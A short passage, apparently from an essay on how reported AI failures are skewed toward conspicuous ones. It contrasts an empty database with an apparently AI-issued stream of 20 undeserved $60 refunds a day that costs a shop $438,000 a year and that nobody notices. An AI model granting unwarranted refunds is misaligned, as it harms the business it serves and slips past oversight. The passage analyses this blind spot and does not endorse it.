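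The selection also favours failures that somebody notices. An empty database or a shop that can't sell attracts attention within minutes. The 20 undeserved $60 refunds a day in the earlier example would cost the shop $438,000 a year, but the customers would have no reason to complain and nobody would report an incident.
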